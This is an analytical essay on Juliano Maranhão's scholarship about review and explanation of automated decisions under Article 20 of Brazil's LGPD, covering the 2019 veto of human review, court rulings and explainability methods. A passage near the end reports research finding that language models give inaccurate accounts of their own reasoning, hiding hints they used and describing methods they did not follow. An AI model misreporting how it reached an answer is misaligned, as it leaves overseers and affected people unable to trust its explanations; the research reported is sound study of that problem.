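# Juliano Maranhão on explanation and review of automated decisions under Brazil's data protection law

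## Article 20 of the LGPD and Maranhão's writing on it

Brazil's General Data Protection Law (Law 13,709 of 2018), known by its Portuguese initials, LGPD, governs how companies and public bodies handle personal data. Its Article 20 covers decisions that computers make about people without human involvement. People may ask for a review of any such decision that affects their interests, and for information on how it was made. The article is short and leaves much open, including who or what must do the review. Juliano Maranhão, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, has written since 2019 on credit data, automated decisions and what these two rights require of companies, often with the legal scholar Marco Almada.

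Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's software calculates a score from her income, debts and payment history, then rejects her application without any employee looking at the file. The LGPD calls her the data subject, meaning the person whose data is processed, and calls the bank the controller because it decides how and why to process the data. Under Article 20, she can ask the bank to review the decision and tell her what criteria and procedures led to it. This doesn't entitle her to the loan, and the review may end in another refusal.

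### What the article provides

The opening paragraph of Article 20 gives data subjects the right to review of decisions that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and affect their interests. It expressly includes decisions meant to define someone's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile, or aspects of their personality. *Contribuições e limites da Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados* (Almada and Maranhão, 2023) quotes the paragraph in full.

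The word "solely" narrows the right, because a decision in which a loan officer takes a real part falls outside it. Almada and Maranhão read "interests" broadly, to cover any legally recognised interest, at least until courts or regulators say otherwise. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter and applies only to decisions with legal effects or effects of similar weight, such as the loss of a job. A refused loan would probably meet either test, but a shopper whom a store's software leaves out of a discount might have a claim only in Brazil.

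Article 20's reference to profiles matters particularly for credit. Almada and Maranhão read it as covering both the making of a profile and its later use. If a human officer grants or refuses credit based on an individual score, the applicant cannot call the officer's decision solely automated, but she could still ask for a review of the score. That seems a fair reading of the text, though it depends on the term "profile", which the LGPD mentions in Articles 12 and 20 but never defines.

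Paragraph 1 of the article, in the compiled text of the Presidência da República's *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018* (2018), requires the controller to give, on request, clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind the automated decision. Lawyers derive the right to explanation from this paragraph, although the word "explanation" does not appear in it. The same sentence protects commercial and industrial secrets, so the bank can try to withhold details of its scoring formula. The law does not specify how much a secret may cover.

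As a check on controllers that withhold information on grounds of secrecy, paragraph 2 allows Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, to audit their processing for discriminatory aspects. The power is discretionary and, as worded, narrow. If the bank refused our applicant because of a programming fault that affects people at random, an audit for discrimination could find nothing wrong. Even if an audit succeeded, the ANPD would be the first to learn the results, and paragraph 2 does not require anyone to pass an explanation on to the applicant.

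### How the human reviewer disappeared

None of this says who performs the review. The version that Congress passed in 2018 did: it gave a right to review by a "natural person", the legal term for a human being as opposed to a company. In December of that year President Michel Temer issued Provisional Measure 869, which took those words out. (A provisional measure is a presidential decree that has the force of law at once but lapses unless Congress converts it into a statute.)

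Congress then tried to restore human review while converting the measure into law. Its new paragraph 3 required a natural person to carry out the review, under rules that the ANPD would write taking into account the nature and size of the organisation or the volume of its processing. This was milder than the 2018 wording, which had no such adjustment for small firms.

President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph on 8 July 2019. His reasons are in the Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019), which lists the ministries of the Economy and of Science and Technology, the federal comptroller's office and the Central Bank among the bodies he consulted. He argued that the paragraph would open every solely automated decision to human review, making the business plans of many companies, especially startups, unworkable. He also argued that it would interfere with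 credit risk analysis and new business models at financial institutions, reducing the supply of credit to consumers, which would in turn affect inflation and monetary policy.

The credit argument is at least specific, and the Central Bank's involvement gives it some weight. But the veto message leaves out the half of the paragraph that addressed this concern. The ANPD was to scale the duty to the size of the firm, and a human would have had to review only the decisions that people contested. The expense would have depended on how many people asked for review, and the message gives no estimate.

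A civil-society coalition asked Congress to reverse the veto. Congresso em Foco's *Propostas sobre proteção de dados pessoais são debatidas no Congresso* reported the coalition's argument that automated systems make errors because of bad data analysis and faulty design, and that their classifications of people already determine access to credit and jobs. On 24 September 2019, Congress upheld three of the other eight vetoes on the data protection legislation and rejected five. The Congresso Nacional's *Resultado geral da apuração da cédula* (2019), the tally sheet for that day's bulk ballot on vetoes, lists paragraph 3 of Article 20 as set aside for a separate vote, which the Communist Party of Brazil had requested. The party's deputy Orlando Silva declined to give up the separate vote when the presiding senator, Davi Alcolumbre, sought a deal to speed up the sitting. Congress voted on the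 paragraph 3 veto on 2 October.

The debate is recorded verbatim in the Congresso Nacional's *18ª Sessão Conjunta* (2019). Silva argued that the people who write algorithms make mistakes that can damage lives, and that the ANPD would treat small companies and startups differently. Vinicius Poit of the Novo party disagreed, asking how an entrepreneur and a friend could review each error by hand if their program suddenly served 100,000 people. He also said that humans cannot review some algorithms at all. Joice Hasselmann, speaking for the government, said that the cost of hiring reviewers would keep startups out of Brazil.

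Poit's second point also counts against paragraph 1, which nobody was proposing to repeal. If no human can review what an algorithm did, it is hard to see how the controller could meet its duty under that paragraph to give clear information on the criteria. Celso Russomanno, who wanted the veto overturned, assured his colleagues that human review meant only correcting mistyped data, which one person, possibly the startup's owner, could do. But Article 18 of the LGPD already grants a right to have data corrected, so on his account paragraph 3 would have added very little.

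Secondary accounts of the vote are slightly inaccurate, but Congress's record gives the correct result. Overriding a veto requires an absolute majority of the members of each house, which Serpro's *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019) gives as 257 deputies and 41 senators.

| House | To keep the veto | To override it | Needed to override | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
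| Chamber of Deputies | 163 | 261 | 257 | Veto rejected |
| Senate | 15 | 40 | 41 | Veto upheld |

The deputies rejected the veto with four votes more than they needed, although Serpro, the federal government's IT company, wrote that both houses had kept it. Almada and Maranhão write that both houses favoured restoring the human reviewer but that the vote fell short of an absolute majority. Only the Senate fell short, by one vote. Alcolumbre had counted 70 senators as present, but by eight in the evening many had returned to their offices, and he had staff phone party leaders to call them back. The Brazilian Democratic Movement, a large centrist party, switched sides during the voting to oppose the veto. Rodrigo Cunha, a senator who also opposed it, asked for more time so that more colleagues could arrive. Alcolumbre allowed ten more minutes and later closed the vote with 55 senators having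 voted for or against.

Since Provisional Measure 869, Article 20 has therefore not specified who or what must carry out the review. Serpro concluded that another machine may do it. Almada and Maranhão conclude that the legislature ended up rejecting a definition of the right as a right to human review. They are formally correct, but 301 of the 479 members who voted for or against the veto wanted a human reviewer. The LGPD's rights came into force only in September 2020, so the 2018 text's requirement of a human reviewer never took effect.

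### From data to a prediction, and from a prediction to a decision

How automated decision systems work determines what a reviewer would see. Maranhão, Florêncio and Almada (2021), in *Inteligência artificial aplicada ao direito e o direito da inteligência artificial*, use a textbook definition of an algorithm as a well-defined computer procedure that takes some values as input and produces others as output. Long division is an algorithm in this sense, but they remark that hardly anyone would call a machine intelligent for doing it.

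In machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence behind most modern scoring, programmers do not write the lending rule themselves. They supply records of past borrowers (income, debts, late payments) together with what happened to each loan. A training program then looks for numerical weights that make the model's outputs fit those known outcomes. In one of the simplest models, the computer multiplies each fact about a borrower by its weight, adds up the results and a constant to get a total *z*, and converts that total into a probability of default:

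*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Training starts from arbitrary weights, compares the predicted probabilities with whether the borrowers defaulted, adjusts the weights to shrink the error, and repeats. The trained model can then assess a new applicant. If her total comes to −2, her estimated probability of default is about 12%. Larger models replace the single sum with a long chain of calculations, so even specialists may be unable to explain a particular result, a difficulty the literature calls opacity.

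The 12% is a prediction. The bank refuses her only when it applies a further rule, perhaps to turn down every applicant above 10%. A competitor with the same model and a 15% cut-off would lend to her. Somebody at the bank chose the 10% cut-off, and that choice reflects how much risk the bank wants to carry as well as anything the data show about her.

Almada and Maranhão make the same distinction for software that screens job applications. The program evaluates the candidate, but in their view the decision itself is the action that follows, which is to let the candidate advance to the next stage or not. Information can be true or false, whereas an action is right or wrong, lawful or unlawful, suitable or unsuitable for its purpose. A bank could therefore treat our applicant unlawfully even if all its facts about her were correct, and correcting her data would not help her.

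The distinction works well for a recorded income or a missed payment, but less well for a probability. Once the bank has refused her, she never gets the chance to repay, so no later event can show whether 12% was a good estimate in her case. She can challenge the input data, the way the model was built, or the cut-off, but she cannot directly show that the score is false.

### Maranhão and the writings that bear on Article 20

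Maranhão came to these questions from legal theory. In 2021 he was an associate professor in the University of São Paulo's Department of Philosophy and General Theory of Law, and he had earlier published a book of studies on logic and law. He directed Lawgorithm, a research association for artificial intelligence and law, and sat on the steering committee of the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law. He has also worked with Legal Grounds, an institute concerned with digital technology regulation. In 2022 he joined the Senate's commission of jurists on artificial intelligence.

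Maranhão co-wrote all five of the most relevant works, so he shares the views in them with his co-authors. The earliest, a 2019 work with the lawyer Ricardo Campos, is on credit data. Almada and Maranhão later cite it on how credit bureaus build increasingly complete scores and profiles of people. Maranhão and Campos returned to credit in *Inteligência artificial, credit scoring e proteção de dados* (2023), a chapter in a treatise on data protection.

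Maranhão co-wrote two further works in 2021. One, with Almada and Fabio Cozman, a computer scientist at the same university, examined different conceptions of explanation and what each would mean for a right to explanation. The other, with Almada and Juliana Abrusio Florêncio, both then researchers at Lawgorithm, surveyed the field of artificial intelligence and law. Maranhão and colleagues connect the two rights in Article 20 more tightly than the statute does. They argue that people need to be able to understand a decision in human terms to contest it or have it reviewed, so some set of criteria must have determined the outcome. If they are right, a bank that cannot explain a refusal will also struggle to review it properly.

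The 2023 article with Almada is the one most directly about the LGPD. It draws on both law and engineering, as Almada, its first author, has a law degree and a master's in electrical engineering. It argues that Brazil's rules on automated decisions differ enough from Europe's that companies cannot simply adopt technical safeguards designed for the GDPR. It also reads Article 20 together with Article 46, which establishes the duty of data protection by design and so requires controllers to build safeguards into a system from its conception. These safeguards matter because a person must make a request to use the right in Article 20, but may not know that a computer made the decision.

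## The right to review and who must carry it out

The right to correction in Article 18 of the LGPD concerns whether stored information is true. Under Almada and Maranhão's distinction between information and action, the right to review instead concerns how a controller reached a decision and what it did as a result.

Suppose screening software rejects a job applicant because of a two-year gap in her employment. If the gap is a typing error, Article 18 entitles her to have the record fixed, but that right does not oblige the employer to reopen her application. If the gap is real because she spent two years looking after a parent, she has nothing to correct, but a review would let her argue that it is unfair to reject her for it. The review would have to cover each step that led to the rejection, though it might end in another rejection.

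The two rights are harder to separate in other cases. Almada and Maranhão think review comes close to correction when a decision is purely informational, such as a system's determination of whether someone qualifies for a social benefit. This example is odd because refusing a benefit stops a payment, so it is an action in the same sense as rejecting a job applicant. The claimant may also want to dispute how the agency applied its rules as well as what it recorded about her.

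### What a review protects

Almada and Maranhão argue that review serves three interests: accuracy, the values that automation affects, and the chance to contest a decision without going to court.

Accuracy involves more than good data. A lender with perfect records may still have a badly designed model or malfunctioning software, and correcting the applicant's file would fix neither problem. The authors connect the interest in accuracy to two principles in Article 6 of the LGPD, data quality and the prevention of harm.

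People may also object to a decision without claiming it was mistaken. Developers make value judgments when they build a system, such as whether a lender should count an applicant's neighbourhood against her. Almada and Maranhão regard these judgments as open to dispute, since the answers vary by context and change over time. They cite the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt for the view that people should be able to contest automated decisions even when the machine outperforms a human.

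Anyone can already sue over the misuse of personal data, but few would over a small loan. Review lets them challenge the outcome, or the process behind it, directly with the company. The authors doubt that many people will complain about the process when they don't object to the result.

The right to review protects the individual who requests it. If a hiring system rejects women more often than men, a rejected woman can request a review of her own case, but the pattern is visible only across many cases. Almada and Maranhão accept that Article 20 offers too little protection against this kind of collective harm.

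### Does a right to review permit automation?

Almada and Maranhão also draw a conclusion from Article 20 that favours companies. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Article 20 gives people a right to request review of solely automated decisions.
2. A right to review such decisions presupposes that controllers may make them.
3. Controllers must still meet the LGPD's other requirements, including one of the legal grounds for processing in Article 7, or in Article 11 for sensitive data such as health records.
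4. Within those limits, the permission is stronger than the mere absence of a prohibition and reflects a right of the controller.

The second premise is plausible for review, though it is not true of remedies in general. The law lets a robbery victim claim compensation, but this does not imply that robbery is permitted. A review assesses whether a decision was a good one and may uphold it, which would make little sense if all such decisions were unlawful. Article 20 is therefore decent evidence that the legislature expected companies to automate decisions lawfully.

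It is weaker evidence for the fourth step. A legislature can tolerate a practice and provide a remedy for its bad results without entitling anyone to continue it. The difference would matter if the ANPD tried to stop banks from automating some type of decision because of the harm it caused. A bank with a right to automate could resist more easily than one that simply had not been prohibited from automating before. Almada and Maranhão also narrow their own conclusion later in the article, where they call the right to review essential to the lawfulness of an automated decision, which would mean that a bank without a working review procedure has no permission to automate.

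Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Some European scholars read it as a right that people must invoke, which would bring it close to the Brazilian model, but Almada and Maranhão report that European courts and regulators tend to treat it as a prohibition. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed that reading in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, some months after their article appeared. The prohibition does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention.

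A European bank must therefore find an exception before it automates a loan decision, while a Brazilian bank needs only an ordinary legal ground for using the data and must answer requests for review afterwards. Brazil's rule also covers more decisions, although Almada and Maranhão note that European authorities have interpreted their own threshold of significance broadly. Almada and Maranhão warn Brazilian companies against copying European procedures. A company that did so would build prior controls that the LGPD does not require, and might still be unprepared for the number of reviews the law allows.

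### Credit scores and human lenders

Almada and Maranhão treat a loan officer's decision as falling outside Article 20 but the score used to make it as reviewable. These positions are compatible if assigning the score is itself a decision, made by the software and separate from the officer's decision to refuse the loan.

This reading fits less well with the authors' account of a decision as the action that follows an evaluation. A credit score is an evaluation, so on that account only the loan officer makes a decision. The authors can reply that the statute counts profiling as a decision whatever the general concept may be, which is probably enough for a lawyer. But the applicant's remedy is still incomplete, because even if a review improves her score, the officer's refusal stands and Article 20 gives her no right to make the officer reconsider it.

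The SCHUFA case involved almost exactly this situation. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, gave a lender a woman's score, and the lender refused her credit. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the bureau told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that its clients made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, because the bureau could say it had decided nothing and the lender could say it did not know how the score was calculated.

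Almada and Maranhão had reached a similar result for Brazil from the text of the LGPD. Their version is easier for an applicant to use, because she would need to show only that software produced her profile, while a European applicant has to show that the lender relied heavily on the score, which she may be unable to know. But a European applicant who succeeds gets more, because the bureau must then justify automating the score at all. A Brazilian bureau has to provide only a review, which another machine might carry out.

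Neither approach covers every case in which a person's involvement is only nominal. If an employee approves whatever the software recommends, the decision may fall outside Article 20, and if the software has produced no profile, there is nothing else to review. Almada and Maranhão concede that human involvement is hard to delimit in practice, and they favour a broad reading of what counts as automated. They would also use the duty of data protection by design to protect people when a decision is only partly automated.

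### When the reviewer must be human

The 2019 veto leaves no general duty of human review, but Almada and Maranhão argue that the controller still owes the person an effective review, so a human must carry it out in any type of case where no machine can. The ANPD may then require human review for those cases in a binding standard, because Article 46 of the LGPD empowers it to set minimum technical standards against unlawful or inadequate processing. Article 46 also requires the ANPD to take account of the state of technology, so Almada and Maranhão think the requirement would lose its legal basis once software could review such cases effectively.

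This restores much of what the veto removed. In 2023 Almada and Maranhão thought automated review was viable only for particularly simple tasks, and not for most of the decisions that companies were automating or planned to automate. On their account, most controllers already needed human reviewers, even without a rule from the ANPD.

Companies have two plausible objections. The vetoed paragraph would have told the ANPD to regulate human review, so a company could argue that the veto removed that power. Almada and Maranhão would reply that the veto blocked a duty covering all solely automated decisions and left the ANPD free to act in specific cases. The president's stated reasons are consistent with that reply, since they concerned the burden of a universal duty. The second objection is that Article 46 appears in the LGPD's chapter on security and good practice, and that human review is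 an odd fit for a technical standard. Almada and Maranhão rely on the article's broad wording, which covers any form of inadequate or unlawful processing and mentions administrative measures as well as technical ones. Their reading is arguable, but a court could easily disagree.

The authors are stricter about attempts to reduce the number of reviews. Under Brazil's Constitution, regulations exist to carry out statutes faithfully. The ANPD could therefore set a simplified procedure for trivial decisions, such as a shopper's lost discount, but they doubt that it could exempt those decisions altogether. An exemption would take away a right that Congress gave people, whereas requiring a human reviewer specifies how a company must respect that right.

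The ANPD has been slow to settle any of this. *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026* (Machado and Vieira, 2026) reports on the agency's rule-making plans up to the end of June 2026. Article 20 appears in two projects, on data subjects' rights and on artificial intelligence (AI), both carried over from the 2023–2024 agenda. The AI project follows a public consultation that the ANPD opened in November 2024, and will consider "interpretive parameters" for the right to review. The agenda describes a separate project on Article 46 in terms of minimum security standards. The ANPD may still require human reviewers in some cases, but its plans do not suggest that it intends to use the power that Almada and Maranhão identified.

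### What the courts have done

Judges have had to decide cases in the meantime. The leading ruling came on 18 June 2024 from the Third Panel of the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for federal statutory law. Velloso and Souza (2025) describe the case in *O descredenciamento sumário de motoristas de aplicativo*. A man sued the ride-hailing company 99 for removing his driver profile, saying that he had never driven for it and that someone had used his details to create a fake account. The lower courts rejected his story and held that the contract allowed the company to remove him.

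The panel, led by Justice Nancy Andrighi, held that the information behind a driver's removal, which may include passengers' complaints, is personal data. The driver may therefore demand the reasons for the removal and ask for a review under Article 20. A platform may suspend someone at once over a serious accusation, such as sexual harassment, racism or assault, provided it hears a defence afterwards. The driver in this case still lost, because the company had told him its reasons, he had been able to respond, and the panel could not re-examine the facts.

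Article 20 applies only to solely automated decisions, but Velloso and Souza mention no finding that 99 removed the man without human involvement, so the reasoning as they report it omits a step. The ruling concerns reasons and a chance to respond, and does not settle who must conduct the review. Uber's terms, which they quote as of September 2024, show how little a platform might offer. Uber would accept a request for review "in certain cases", a restriction that Article 20 does not contain. The driver could not work while the request was pending, and the result was final and at Uber's sole discretion.

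Lower courts have applied the right unevenly since then. Silva, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Relatório Painel LGPD nos Tribunais*, studied 5,555 rulings from October 2024 to October 2025, selected for their relevance to the LGPD. The right to review appears in 230 of them, more than any other data subject right. State courts handled about 65% of the cases on review and labour courts 34%. Many involve drivers and couriers whom platforms had blocked. Some judges hold that an automated block is unlawful if the worker had no chance to defend himself and no human reviewed the decision, and they order the platform to pay damages and restore the account. Others refuse compensation unless the worker proves he asked the platform for a review before suing.

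That second line of cases works against the people who should benefit from one of Almada and Maranhão's three interests, the use of review to avoid court. If asking for review becomes a condition of getting compensation, someone who never learned that a computer had blocked him may lose because he didn't ask.

Silva and colleagues count 94 rulings on credit protection and scoring in which Article 20 comes up, but the judges often rely instead on the older rights in Article 18, such as access, correction and deletion. Those rights do little for an applicant whose data are accurate. The statute's express reference to credit profiles has so far mattered less in court than one would expect from its wording.

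A judge in Minas Gerais gave the article more force in September 2025. A woman had reserved a rental car online, and the company turned her away at the counter, citing an "internal data analysis". When she asked what that meant, the company replied that the LGPD prevented it from telling her. The judge inferred from the company's phrase that the decision was automated, found that it had violated her rights to transparency and review, and awarded damages. The inference is generous, since an employee might have done the analysis, but only the company could have shown this, and it had refused to explain.

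### Competence and legitimacy

Almada and Maranhão's low opinion of automated review reflects the technology of early 2023. Their two examples of what computers handled badly were the ambiguity of legal texts and humour, which depends heavily on context. Ordinary language models can handle both in 2026, so neither is much of a reason to insist on a human reviewer.

The 99 case suggests that better language skills are not always enough for a reviewer. Trip records and passenger complaints could not show whether someone had stolen the man's identity. A reviewer would have needed new evidence, perhaps identity documents or photographs, and the authority to act on it. Software could do much of this if the platform allowed it, but an employee would need more than two minutes per case. A proper test of competence would give human and automated reviewers the same contested decisions and compare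 their answers with the results of a full investigation. The Brazilian rulings of 2024 and 2025 cannot replace such a test, because most were decided on whether the person received reasons and a hearing.

Almada and Maranhão raise a separate worry about legitimacy, asking how anyone can be sure that the reviewing system is making a fair assessment and not just validating the first system's output. Planting known errors among the decisions and counting how many the reviewer catches could partly answer this, though a human who routinely defers to the computer would also do badly on that test. But a driver who has lost her income may also want a person to hear her and answer for the outcome, which more accurate software can't do.

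Several arguments by Brazilian critics support a general duty of human review. Silva and Silva object that the statute creates legal uncertainty by not specifying who must do the review. Almada and Maranhão's solution leaves some of that uncertainty, because until the ANPD acts, each company must judge whether its own software is good enough. Korkmaz (2023), in *Decisões automatizadas*, argues that automated judgment cannot perform interpretation, and looks for standards of "substantial" review that apply collectively as well as individually. Velloso and Souza argue from the constitutional right to a defence that a platform may legitimately remove a driver only if it has given him an opportunity to defend himself. A right to be heard does not determine who must hear the driver, though the judges who treat a block without human review as unlawful seem to assume that it does.

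A duty to have a human review every decision would still be hard to justify when someone has only lost a discount, and it would not guarantee that the reviewer did more than approve the result. A narrower duty for decisions that threaten someone's livelihood is easier to defend, and it need not lapse as Almada and Maranhão suppose. Article 46 directs the ANPD to consider the LGPD's general principles, including accountability, as well as the state of technology. If the ANPD required human review because a person should answer for ending someone's work, better software would not remove the reason for the rule.

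## The right to explanation and the limits of explaining machine learning

Someone has to request a review before a company reviews a decision, and Almada and Maranhão see the main purpose of an explanation as helping people judge whether a review is worth seeking. They argue that the right to review works only if people know enough about how the controller decided to make that judgment. In their view, how far people can contest a decision depends on the scope, depth and quality of the explanation.

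An explanation is meant to let a rejected borrower judge whether she has grounds to challenge the decision. She doesn't need to follow the mathematics of the lender's model to do that. A bank can fail her by saying almost nothing or by sending her ten pages of formulas.

### What stands in the way

Someone who assumes that an employee turned her down will not think to use Article 20. Maranhão, Junquilho and Tasso (2023), in *Transparência sobre o emprego de Inteligência Artificial no Judiciário*, propose that courts disclose when they use AI, how much it influences the result and how to request a review. They would extend this to systems that only influence a human's decision, if the effect on the person is significant. A bank could disclose the same information in a few lines of its refusal letter.

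An applicant may know that software rejected her without knowing what counted against her. Almada and Maranhão describe a credit model that uses hundreds of variables, which a computer selected from correlations across millions of observations. In their 2021 survey, Maranhão and colleagues draw on the work of the researcher Jenna Burrell to attribute opacity to complex mathematics, the scale of the data and unclear institutional practices. They also warn that companies can keep their systems opaque to avoid or confuse regulators. Better technical tools will not help much when a company keeps its system opaque on purpose.

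Even a complete list of factors may give the applicant no grounds to contest a decision. Maranhão and colleagues discuss a system by Verma and others that predicted, with about 75% accuracy, when judges on US appeals courts would disagree. Disagreement correlated most strongly with where the judges sat, how long their opinions were and how many precedents they cited, although the developers had expected ideology to explain it. None of these three factors is a legal reason to disagree, and a long opinion may well be a result of disagreement. Similarly, a lender might find that people who make many calls at night default more often. Telling an applicant this would explain what lowered her score, but not why it should count against her.

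Maranhão and colleagues observe that the LGPD's reference to "criteria and procedures" suits an older type of AI, in which programmers write expert knowledge as explicit rules. A machine-learning model instead has numerical weights, which someone must turn into criteria that a person can discuss.

### A worked example

An invented example, not Maranhão's, shows how much an explanation can depend on the method used to produce it. A bank lends to anyone who scores at least 600. Its model adds 40 points if an applicant has both a stable income and low debt, but nothing if she has only one of them. An applicant with neither scores 560. It is unclear how much of the 40-point shortfall to attribute to her income and how much to her debt.

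One method starts with an applicant who passes both tests and substitutes the real applicant's facts one at a time. If it substitutes her income first, the score falls from 600 to 560 and her debt then makes no difference, so the method attributes the whole 40-point drop to income. If it substitutes her debt first, it attributes the whole drop to debt.

Another method averages the results from the two orders, which gives each factor (40 + 0) / 2 = 20 points. This average is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, and much explanation software is designed to estimate it. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have altered the outcome, instead of dividing the result between factors. Here, both her income and her debt would have had to be different.

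| What the bank tells her | What happens if she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Unstable income cost you 40 points | She proves that her income is stable, and her score stays at 560 |
| High debt cost you 40 points | She proves that she has repaid the debt, and her score stays at 560 |
| Each cost you 20 points | She corrects one, expects 580 and still has 560 |
| You needed both to be different | She knows that she must succeed on both points |

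Each answer is correct by its own method, but the counterfactual is the most useful if she wants the loan. But it doesn't show whether the rule is reasonable. Suppose she is a freelance translator who has never missed a payment. Her best argument might be that low debt should earn some points by itself, or that the bank wrongly treats all freelancers as having unstable incomes. She needs to know the rule to make the first argument, and how the bank defines "stable" to make the second.

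If she had failed only the debt test, every method would have attributed the full 40 points to debt. Their answers differ in her case because the two facts matter in combination. Complex models are valuable partly because they find such combinations, and with hundreds of variables nobody can state the whole rule in a sentence. There may also be many sets of changes that would have got her the loan, and the bank would have to choose which to mention.

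Maranhão drew such distinctions in a 2021 chapter with Cozman and Almada, and Maranhão, Junquilho and Tasso summarise them. An explanation is simulatable if a person can reproduce the result from the relevant factors in a reasonable time, contrastive if it lets them compare the result with plausible alternatives, and contestable if it gives them enough material to challenge the result. Maranhão, Junquilho and Tasso consider contestability the most suitable general standard for the parties to a court case. In the credit example, the counterfactual is contrastive and the full rule is simulatable, but whether either is enough to contest the refusal depends on the applicant's objection.

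Sensitivity analysis and decompositional methods reveal something of a model's internal workings. An "agnostic" method instead uses a simpler, readable model to relate the original model's inputs to its outputs, without examining how the original works inside. Maranhão, Junquilho and Tasso think agnostic explanations may suit people without technical training, but warn that they can miss the factors that mattered. They therefore want courts to state clearly what will count as the explanation. This would give litigants something definite to dispute, though it wouldn't make the explanation accurate.

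### Explanation as a design duty

Almada and Maranhão treat explanation as part of the Article 46 duty of data protection by design, because a bank that waits until its first complaint to consider explanations may find that it cannot explain its model's decisions. They conclude that controllers must consider the right to review when they choose how to automate a decision, and must update measures that become obsolete.

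The authors include explainable AI among the technical measures. Administrative measures include staff training and a dedicated channel for requests, and a small firm with simple processing may be able to rely mostly on these. The authors claim that explainable AI can reduce the informational barriers to seeking review, but not that it removes opacity.

The legal argument is stronger for explanation than for human review, which they also base partly on Article 46. That article requires measures against unlawful processing, and Article 20 already makes it unlawful to refuse clear information about a decision without a valid claim of secrecy. A bank that installs a model it cannot explain is preparing to break that rule. But the duty does not require a particular technique, and the bank could comply by choosing a simpler model that people can read directly.

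Maranhão, Junquilho and Tasso warn that readable models may predict less accurately, but the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that the difference in accuracy is often small when the data is well structured. Credit data mostly is, so a lender that claims to need an opaque model should have to show how much accuracy it would lose without one.

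Almada and Maranhão think the design duty also applies when a loan officer makes the final decision, because the bank is still processing the applicant's data in a way that could harm her. The bank must identify the risks and take suitable measures, but these need not include a separate review, since the officer can reconsider the recommendation. Explanations would also help the officer, who can do little except obey or guess when shown only "560, refuse".

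Article 49 requires the systems themselves to comply with the law's general principles, which include preventing harm. Almada and Maranhão apply it to collective harms that individual requests for review miss, so a bank should look for discriminatory patterns without waiting for a complaint.

However, looking for discrimination may require more personal data. A bank that has never recorded its applicants' race cannot directly compare refusal rates by race. Collecting that information would conflict with data minimisation, the principle that controllers should process no more personal data than they need. Almada and Maranhão recognise the conflict but do not offer a formula for resolving it. They note that the law effectively leaves companies to weigh fundamental rights against each other, which courts already find difficult, and they ask for official guidance, especially for small and medium-sized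 firms. One reasonable compromise would be to collect sensitive data from a sample of applicants, store it separately and use it only for testing.

### Whether the explanations are true

Almada and Maranhão are confident in explainable AI, but they mildly acknowledge that some recent studies point to limits on explanations as a substitute for direct analysis of a system. The work they cite, *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) by Bordt, Finck and colleagues, goes considerably further. It concludes that explanations generated after the fact are unsuitable for meeting the law's transparency aims when the company and the recipient have opposing interests. Several explanations of the same decision may be technically defensible, and the company can choose the one that suits it.

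The invented bank could do this if it knew that the applicant's debt record contained a mistake but her income record did not. It could count income first and tell her that her income lowered her score by 40 points, which would give her no reason to examine the debt record. The bank's statement would be true under the method it had chosen. A regulator could limit this by fixing the method in advance, but that would not make the method right for every applicant.

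Research on language models in 2025 found a different problem, which is that a system's account of its own reasoning can be wrong or incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged this in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average; DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

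These experiments did not involve credit models, and newer language models have replaced the ones they tested. They are still a reason for caution if a bank plans to have a chatbot write its refusal letters. A fluent explanation is not evidence of how the decision was made, and the chatbot may have no information about the separate model that produced the score.

The sociologist Elena Esposito questions whether explanations need to reveal a machine's workings. In *Transparência versus explicação*, she points out that people explain themselves without disclosing their neural connections, and argues that algorithms likewise need only produce reformulations that make sense to the listener. In law, she worries more about too much explanation than too little, because very precise explanations could leave less room for interpretation and so make legal decisions harder to contest.

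Almada partly agreed with her in earlier work. Franzolin, Monteiro and De Laurentis (2025), in *A (In) Existência de Um Direito à Explicação de Decisões Automatizadas*, report his 2019 argument that for very complex systems it may be better to explain the factors behind a decision than the internal computation. People could receive a report on whether the system had followed its decision rules, and if it had not, they would have grounds to ask for human intervention.

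Esposito is right that a borrower rarely needs the internal computation, but an explanation the borrower understands can still mislead. If the bank said "High debt lowered your score by 40 points," our applicant would understand it and try to reduce the debt, which cannot change the result by itself. Maranhão's purpose therefore requires more than Esposito's test. What the bank says about the factors must also hold true of the model when the applicant acts on it. Esposito's concern about precision applies better to judges interpreting an ambiguous statute than to a bank refusing a loan, where vagueness usually works against the applicant.

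### Does the LGPD contain the right?

Brazilian lawyers disagree about whether the country's data protection law (LGPD) grants a right to explanation. Monteiro (2018), in *Existe um direito à explicação na Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados*, argues that it does, and that the right is broader than in Europe. He derives it from the principle of transparency and defines it as a right to enough intelligible information to understand the logic and criteria behind the processing. He writes that before the LGPD, Brazilian law guaranteed such explanations only for automated credit decisions.

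Franzolin and colleagues argue that the LGPD does not expressly grant data subjects a right to explanation, whereas Brazil's AI bill does. Following Wachter and others, they distinguish between explaining how a system works in general and explaining why it reached a particular decision. A company can give the general explanation in advance, but it can explain a particular decision only afterwards. They find that the right to an explanation after the fact is still restricted.

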